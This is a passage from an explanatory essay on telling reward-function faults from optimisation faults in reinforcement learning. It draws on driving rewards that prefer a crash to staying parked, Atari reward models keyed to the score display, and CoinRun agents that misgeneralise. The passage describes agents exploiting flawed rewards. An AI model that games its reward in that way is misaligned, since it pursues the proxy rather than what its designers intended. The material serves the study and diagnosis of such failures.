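Reward model B shows why the score has to include the penalty. An experimenter who compared only the rewards would think training had missed a higher-scoring policy and might train for longer, which would not help. Lowering β below 0.05 would put the policies in the right order, but it would also let the policy move further towards outputs the reward model may score wrongly. With reward model C, longer training could reach the better policy, but it could also reach a policy with a score of 6 that people hate.

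The frozen Atari rewards fail this test in the same way as reward model A, because in three games they rated later policies above earlier ones that were better. The maze with the moved wall resembles reward model C, because policies trained on the true reward scored lower on the true reward than policies trained on the preference reward.

The test can also distinguish between the two CoinRun designers, whose agents had identical weights. Each designer uses their reward to score a policy that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end, in levels where the coin is somewhere else. Under the reward for getting the coin, the coin-seeking policy scores higher, so the fault lies in the training. Under the reward for reaching the end, it scores no higher than the policy that runs past the coin, so the fault lies in the reward.

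Few papers publish the numbers needed to tell these faults apart. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined eight papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive as well as what to achieve. Only three reported how well their policies scored on the reward used in training. The others used separate measures, such as how often the car crashed, so readers can't tell how much of the bad driving came from the reward and how much from poor optimisation.

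### What the test can't settle

A wrong ranking of two policies doesn't prove that the objective's optimum is bad. Under reward model A, a third policy might score 7 and be excellent. Better optimisation would then fix the behaviour, even though the reward model has a real fault. A correct ranking of two policies is also weak evidence about how the reward ranks all the others. A reward like Mirage would correctly rank any two policies that stayed away from the mirage.

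If the reward model changed during training, the experimenter also has to score the policies with the version that trained them, because the final version may rank them differently. Human-written answers can serve as the better policy, but they come without the probabilities needed to calculate a KL divergence, so the experimenter can compare only their rewards. Detecting a small difference in score between two policies takes many samples. If the difference varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2, its average over 400 prompts still has a standard error of 0.1.

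Even if training missed a better policy, changing the optimiser may not be the easiest fix, since a different reward may be easier to learn from.

### Comparing single runs

Knox and colleagues apply a similar idea to single runs, which lets them check a reward before training anything. They compared two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Nobody would normally prefer the crash, but seven of the nine published rewards they could evaluate gave it the higher return.

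The other two rewards ranked these runs correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each reward would accept. They looked for the probability p of a successful drive at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

Suppose a 10-kilometre drive is worth 100 if it succeeds and −50 if it ends in a crash halfway, while staying parked is worth 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when the probability of success, p, is one third. A car with that success rate crashes on two out of three trips, or once every 10 kilometres on average. For driving to beat staying parked only when the car averages more than a million kilometres per collision, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 10 million.

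Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a crash rate about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, though, and needn't meet the standards of real roads.

Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic penalty can teach a beginner never to move. They suggest keeping the goal fixed and changing the training, either by starting from a better policy or by beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

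They also propose a check for unwanted behaviour that a trained policy has already shown. The experimenter takes a run that contains the behaviour, changes the run as little as possible to remove it, and computes the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. This check doesn't require a second policy, but the comparison is only fair if an agent could produce the edited run.

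Which discount factor to use depends on the question. Knox and colleagues left discounting out because they wanted to know whether the rewards describe good driving. Someone who wants to know why a policy crashes should use the discount factor from its training. For example, suppose a reward function gives 0.1 for each step of progress and −100 for a crash, and a car crashes after 500 steps. Without discounting, the drive's return is −50, which is worse than the 0 for staying parked. With a discount factor of 0.99, the progress is worth 9.9 at the start of the drive and the crash −0.66, for a total of about 9.3, so the training objective favours the drive that ends in a crash.

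### Looking inside a learned reward

Inspecting the reward model can suggest which runs to compare when comparing returns. Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that affect the reward most, and then altered the inputs to test their guesses about what the model was computing. In the grid with goal blocks, the true reward depends on where the goal was before the agent moved, but the saliency map showed that the model mostly used the image after the move. They guessed that the model only checked whether a goal was visible, and tests with altered images confirmed it.

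Michaud and colleagues also examined reward models for two Atari games. The Breakout model mostly used the position of the ball. The Seaquest model used the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward. In Breakout the display changes one step later, so the model can't use it to predict the current reward. When they removed the display, the Seaquest model's output became much noisier, while the Breakout model's stayed the same. They then trained policies with and without the display and scored them on the true reward.

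| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Without the display, policies trained on the learned reward reached 58% of the return of policies trained on the true reward in Seaquest but only 35% in Breakout, even though the Seaquest reward had looked worse on inspection. These percentages are rough because the table gives no margins of error.

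Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency maps give equal weight to all changes in the output, including those that don't change the best policy. They also warn that finding no fault by inspection can create a false sense of security. Inspection is most useful for finding possible faults, which a comparison of returns or a new training run can then confirm.

They argue that the reward is worth inspecting as well as the policy because a goal is often simpler than the means of achieving it. They expect this difference to grow as agents become more capable. The reward may not be simpler when it is a model with billions of parameters, which can be as hard to understand as the policy it trains.

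### What each control isolates

When neither inspection nor a comparison of scores settles the matter, the experimenter can train more policies and change one thing at a time.

| Control | What changes | What a different result suggests | What the same result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Only the random numbers | Chance played a large part | Any fault that affects every run |
| Second optimiser | The algorithm, settings or budget | The result depends on the training procedure | Both optimisers may be too weak to reach the reward's fault |
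| Second starting policy | The model that training begins from | The result depends on what that model already did | Neither model may produce the outputs that the reward misjudges |
| Changed environment | The levels, prompts or physical rules | The old result relied on something in the old environment | Other changes may still matter |

Relearning tests whether the reward still works without further correction, and a random-reward control shows how much of an improvement training can produce without information from the reward.

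Running the old policy in a changed environment tests the policy, while training a new policy there on the same reward tests the reward. The CoinRun agent failed the first test, but its reward did well in the second. The learned reward for the goal blocks would fail the second test in the grid that Michaud and colleagues imagined.

The starting policy determines which reward errors come up in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that errors barely affect training if they are confined to outputs that the starting policy almost never produces. The guarantee weakens quickly with longer training. In one idealised setting, it covers outputs with a starting probability below about one in two million, but after twice as much training it covers only those below one in 49 billion. These limits are very cautious, so errors on more likely outputs may also be harmless. But if training starts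 from another model that regularly produces the misjudged outputs, that model will soon be rewarded for them.

All of these controls rely on a change in one component having a similar effect whatever the others are, which isn't always true. If reward A trains the better policy with one optimiser but reward B does with another, the result depends on the combination, and further controls can't show that it comes from the reward or the optimiser alone.

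### Whether a reward is good in itself

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from such combinations. Some judge a reward as a specification, regardless of which algorithm later learns from it. Gleave and colleagues and *STARC* propose distances that rest on this view, since they can be computed without a learner. Knox and colleagues want to evaluate a reward independently of the algorithm that will optimise it, and they think it is a mistake in principle to change the problem to suit a candidate solution.

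Others judge a reward as a training signal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which Razin co-wrote, argues that distance from the true reward isn't enough to judge a proxy reward, because the effect of an error depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm.

A small example shows how an error can even help. In the simplest version of the paper's model, training raises the score that determines an output's probability at the rate

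probability of the output × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a bad one 69% of the time. The intended rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0, so the average reward is 0.19.

| Answer | Probability | Rate with intended rewards | Rate if the mediocre answer gets 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 0.008 | 0.010 |
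| Mediocre | 30% | 0.123 | −0.003 |
| Bad | 69% | −0.131 | −0.007 |

With the intended rewards, the mediocre answer gains probability about 15 times as fast as the excellent one. It soon becomes the policy's usual answer, and progress towards the excellent answer can then stall for a very long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, only the excellent answer gains probability. The proxy is less accurate, because it doesn't separate mediocre answers from bad ones, but it is a better signal for this policy. The error would make little difference to a policy that already gives the excellent answer most of the time.

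Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" goes further, arguing that reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. If he is right, knowing which policy would maximise a reward may be little help in predicting how a real learner will behave, and a perfect ranking of policies would be less useful for this than the specification view assumes.

The results so far don't consistently favour either view. Distances computed without a learner mostly worked well in the maze, but the ranking of rewards in Hungry-Thirsty depended heavily on the algorithm. The two findings are compatible, because a badly wrong reward can fail with every competent learner even if the ranking of many passable rewards depends on the learner.

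The training-signal view still needs a specification. An error counts as beneficial only if it speeds up progress on the intended reward, so someone must already have decided what that reward is. The optimal reward problem likewise needs a separate measure of fitness. The specification view is also incomplete, because a designer who has the right reward still needs a policy and may need a different reward to train it.
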